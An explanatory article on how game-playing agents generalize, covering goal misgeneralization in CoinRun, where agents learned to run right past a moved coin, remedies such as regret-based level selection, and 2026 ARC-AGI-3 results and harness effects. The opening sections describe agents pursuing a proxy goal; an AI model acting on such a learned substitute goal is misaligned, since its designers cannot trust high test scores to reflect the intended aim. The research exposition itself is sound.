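An agent can score far above random play on thousands of new levels and still have learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with agents trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents could still jump over pits and avoid enemies, but they ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

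Ordinary held-out levels could not have exposed the problem. Consider one policy that heads for the coin and another that heads for the far right, and suppose they are equally skilful. In every level that the CoinRun program can make, the coin is at the far right, so the two policies go to the same place. In the notation used earlier for the generalization gap,

$$R_\theta(\pi_{\text{coin}}) = R_\theta(\pi_{\text{right}}) \quad \text{for every level } \theta \text{ in } \Theta$$

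where $\Theta$ is the set of all levels the program can make. If the rewards are equal on every level, they are equal on average over any training set and any test set. Both policies could reach the coin in 98% of the training levels and 98% of new ones, and both would have a gap of zero.

Training on more levels doesn't teach a CoinRun agent that the coin matters more than the right-hand end of the level. More variety makes a cue like Sonic's clock less useful, but running right works in every CoinRun level, including the roughly 2 million seen by the agent OpenAI trained on an unlimited supply of levels.

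The agent arguably made no mistake, because its training rewarded both goals equally and nothing in the levels indicated which one the designers had in mind. A person would probably go for the coin, but people know from other games that coins are worth collecting. The agent's behaviour is still a problem for anyone who wants to use it, because the high test score doesn't show that the agent will ignore the coin. A tester can only find that out by thinking to move the coin.

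### Ways to teach the intended goal

The most direct remedy is to include training levels in which the two goals conflict. Alver and Precup had already done something similar in 2020 because they wanted a version of CoinRun that required exploration. They placed the coin at either the far left or the far right, so an agent that always ran right would fail when the coin was on the left. With enough training levels, their agent learned to search for the coin in its first episode and go straight to it in the second.

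In a more complicated game, designers may not know which levels would separate the intended goal from its substitutes, or such levels may be very rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that choosing the training levels automatically can help. The method looks for levels where the agent has the most regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earns:

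$$\text{regret}_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} R_\theta(\pi') - R_\theta(\pi)$$

Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and the agent always runs right. If the coin is at the far right of the level, the agent earns all 10 points, so its regret is 0. If the coin is on the left, the agent earns 0, so its regret is 10. Training then concentrates on levels with the coin on the left.

Choosing the levels where the agent earns least would be less reliable. If a wall surrounds the coin, every agent earns 0, so the level looks as bad as one with the coin on the left, but the agent can learn nothing from it. The regret method avoids choosing the walled level because its regret is 0. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* confirms that training for the worst-case reward can still produce the wrong goal when some levels offer little reward to any agent. However, the regret method only works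 if the program can make levels with the coin in other places, because a skilled agent that runs right has almost no regret on any of the original CoinRun levels.

Other researchers have tried giving the agent a description of its task in words, which could supply the information that the levels leave out. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) instead let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This consistently improved its results, but deciding when to ask was difficult. Methods that relied on the agent's internal state, such as its uncertainty, requested help only after the agent had already made mistakes. This is probably because the ground and obstacles look familiar even when the coin is in the wrong place, so an agent that has always succeeded by running right has no reason to be uncertain.

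## Can an agent play a game it has never seen?

In 2026, large pretrained models went from under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI had hoped for this kind of progress in May 2018, when it released the full version of Gym Retro with over 1,000 games. It said that playing new games was a harder problem than playing new levels of Sonic.

### Why a new game is harder than a new level

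On a new Sonic level, most of what an agent has learned still applies. The same button makes Sonic jump, and the exit is still on the right. A different game can change the controls, goal and appearance together. In the shooting game *Gradius*, for example, the player flies a spaceship and scores by hitting enemies. A 2018 agent's network mapped screen images directly to buttons, so if a button jumps in one game and fires in another, practice on the first could make the agent more likely to press the wrong button in the second. The agent could learn the new goal only from the reward, which is rare in many of Gym Retro's games.

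OpenAI wanted to study games "with similar concepts but different appearances". A person who has played Sonic recognizes a pit in another platform game, even if it looks different. OpenAI thought agents would probably need techniques that didn't exist yet to handle the full collection of games.

Earlier work had found some evidence of transfer between Atari games. Actor-Mimic trained one network to imitate expert agents on several games, then used it as the starting point for learning others. Progressive networks froze what an agent had learned on earlier games and added a new network that could use it. PathNet searched for useful routes through a large network and kept the ones that had worked on the first game. Nichol and colleagues report that all three could speed up learning on a new Atari game, though typically not by much. The agents also still had to train on the new game, and learning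 a game faster is a much weaker ability than playing it well the first time.

OpenAI said in 2018 that it looked forward to sharing its progress on the full Gym Retro game collection over the next year. But with its next benchmarks, CoinRun and Procgen, it returned to the easier problem of playing new levels of a familiar game. Even in the 2020 Procgen competition, a new agent learned each hidden game from scratch.

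### Pretrained models and commercial games

The agents that now play unfamiliar games start with far more knowledge than a Sonic agent had. They are large language models trained on huge amounts of text, and usually images, and then trained to reason step by step. A program called a harness gives the model each observation, sends the model's action to the game and determines how much of the earlier play the model receives.

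OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, a Game Boy Advance game, using only the screen image. The model had also beaten the card game *Slay the Spire* and the first stages of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*.

It is hard to know how much of this is transfer. Fans have published detailed guides to *Pokémon FireRed*, and the model's training data probably includes some of them. *Slay the Spire 2* is a better test because it came out after the date when that training data ends. GPT-5.6 Sol beat one of the game's randomized daily challenges. But the game is a sequel, so training data about the first one probably helped, and a single win doesn't show how reliably the model plays. Unlike Sonic, all these games wait for the player to act.

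### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, set up its own studio to make games that could not have appeared in any model's training data. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nothing changes until the player acts.

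At launch, the prompt began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It didn't explain what the keys do or what counts as winning. The model receives the grid as text, along with the current level number, so the only sign of success is reaching the next level. Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine the rules the player has discovered so far.

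The designers tried to prevent models from using knowledge of other games or human culture by excluding letters, numbers, recognizable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". This leaves what the paper calls core knowledge, such as simple geometry, gravity, bouncing, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things act on purpose.

They also considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. To prevent agents from winning by luck, they required that random play beat a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though tutorials could be easier. An agent like JERK, the scripted Sonic agent that ignored the screen, would therefore be unlikely to get far.

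The foundation published only 25 games as a demonstration. It kept 55 "semi-private" games for testing companies' models and another 55 for its own competition. The semi-private games carry a small risk of leaking because the foundation has to send each screen to the company that runs the model. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. In the Sonic benchmark, by contrast, every test level shared its scenery and objects with at least one training level.

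### How the score is computed

An agent has to finish levels in few actions to score well. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the agent takes $a_l$, its score for that level is

$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

with a cap somewhat above 1, so that an unexpected shortcut on one level can't dominate the result. Levels that the agent doesn't finish score 0. Later levels count for more. If a game has $n$ levels and the agent finishes the first $k$, its score for the game is

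$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\; \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by playing the others very efficiently. The final result is the average over all the games.

In a game with six levels, the weights add to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21. An agent that finishes only the first four levels, in as many actions as the human baseline, scores 10/21, or 48%. If it takes twice as many actions, it scores 12%. The foundation also ends an official run when the agent has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so the agent gets 250 actions on a level that takes people 50. Sonic agents had a million timesteps on each level, though each timestep involved a much smaller decision.

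The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games reflects how it selected them. It recruited nearly 500 members of the public, had ten people try each game, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished that level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average human tester scored 48%, so a score of 100% is well above what a typical person achieves.

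### From under 1% to 100%

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best of the four leading models the foundation tested scored 0.5%. An agent could get that score by finishing only the tutorial of every six-level game, using three times as many actions as the human baseline (1/21 × 1/9 ≈ 0.5%). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the next models.

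Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record 30.2% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for a model released in September. In the second analysis, the model scored 99.9% when ARC Prize ran it with a "provider adapter", a harness that uses the memory features the model's developer built for it. The table includes the latest results, which Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* on December 6.

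| Model | 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which doesn't name the harness. The table's figures for the OpenAI and Google models match their adapter scores, so the 97.7% is probably an adapter score too.

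With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Chollet and his colleagues had wrongly expected models to keep needing many more actions than people, even once they could win. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished.

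Systems on much cheaper hardware also did well. The foundation's 2026 competition required entries to run offline, and the research group Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal. In 2025, the same group had won a small preview contest with three hidden games, using a method much closer to those of the Sonic contest. That entry scored 12.58%. It used a small convolutional network, trained with reinforcement learning, to predict which actions would change the screen, so that the agent could explore more efficiently. The two scores come from different games, so they are only a rough measure of progress.

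### How much depends on memory

GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores are 30 points apart, although the model and the games are the same. The main difference is what information the model can retain from one action to the next.

OpenAI had investigated this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so about 40 screens would reach that limit.

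OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning and had the model summarize the history when it grew too long, instead of losing the beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. According to the technology news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standardized approach, without company-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. By September, ARC Prize had decided to report both kinds of score.

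Both positions are reasonable, but the adapter score seems more informative about whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. A model that remembers its last hundred moves still has to work out the rules, and human testers remembered their moves too. The standard harness also tests how well a model writes notes to itself, which is a useful but different skill.

ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra show how much memory matters. With the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the reasoning effort setting. With the adapter, which let the model keep track of the game, more reasoning added very little, and scores stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% even when the setting was "none".

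A harness can also contain hints about the games, in which case the score partly measures the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness. Before the launch, the foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tested them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

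It isn't clear how much of the original difficulty came from reading the grids. *ARC-AGI-3* uses the Duke result to argue that perception was not the limiting factor, since the same model could solve a game in the same format if it had the right strategy. *DiG-bench* (2026) suggests otherwise. It rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close to the original as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, cleared every level of all five. Some of the puzzles are spatial, so the text versions can't have been exact copies, and the public games are easier than the hidden ones, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that in March the models' reasoning was better than their scores implied.

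### Learning a game without retraining

Sonic agents learned a new level by changing the weights of their networks over thousands of attempts. The models that play ARC-AGI-3 can learn a game with their weights fixed. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition system that works this way:

1. The agent forms a hypothesis about a rule of the game and tests it with a short series of actions.
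2. It writes the result to a file. The files list the rules it has confirmed, the hypotheses it has ruled out and any scripts it may want to use again.
3. When the history becomes too long for the model to read at once, the agent continues from its files.

The system used an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on a single graphics card. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, higher than the winner's final score, but leaderboard scores may be inflated, as they were in the Sonic contest. The model's weights also had some exposure to the benchmark, because one of the submissions switched after six hours to a version trained beforehand with reinforcement learning, though not on the test games.

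GPT-6 Astra's notes illustrate this kind of learning. In one game it invented a shorthand for the moving parts, and one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where the first number in each step is the colour of a mechanism. In a separate test where it could write and run code, it built its own tools for *tu93*, a maze with guards. It first wrote a program to find routes, then added one to handle combat, one to handle moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

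Writing notes avoids two of the problems that may have held back the Sonic agents. Fine-tuning can erase old skills, but writing a note doesn't change the network. An agent that records which ideas have failed also has a reason to try something else, unlike the agents in Ghosh and colleagues' guessing game.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 don't show that these models could now beat the Sonic benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based and contain no randomness, and each has a definite solution. Gym Retro pauses between timesteps, so a slow model could in principle play Sonic. But it might have to choose 4,500 actions in one attempt, and many would depend more on timing than on rules it could write down.

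### Proving that a game is new

Hiding the levels of the Sonic final stopped contestants from practising on them. Hiding a game is less effective with a pretrained model, which may have been trained on thousands of similar games.

The foundation had already seen signs of this in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test made up of non-interactive grid puzzles that represent each colour by a number. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention the benchmark or its colours. The model's training data probably included a lot of ARC material. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could go further without seeing any hidden puzzles. It could have a model generate new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this until the practice puzzles covered most of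 what the test might contain.

The same could happen with ARC-AGI-3. The 25 public games show the format, and a company could make many more like them. The foundation tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but outsiders can't inspect the training data of most leading models. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months could reflect better general reasoning, practice on similar games, or both. Practice on the public games alone probably doesn't explain it, because the hidden games use mostly different mechanics.

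The rules of the Sonic contest would have allowed, and even encouraged, practice on similar games. If the 2026 models practised this way, a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 still shows impressive transfer to games they had not played, but from games of the same kind.
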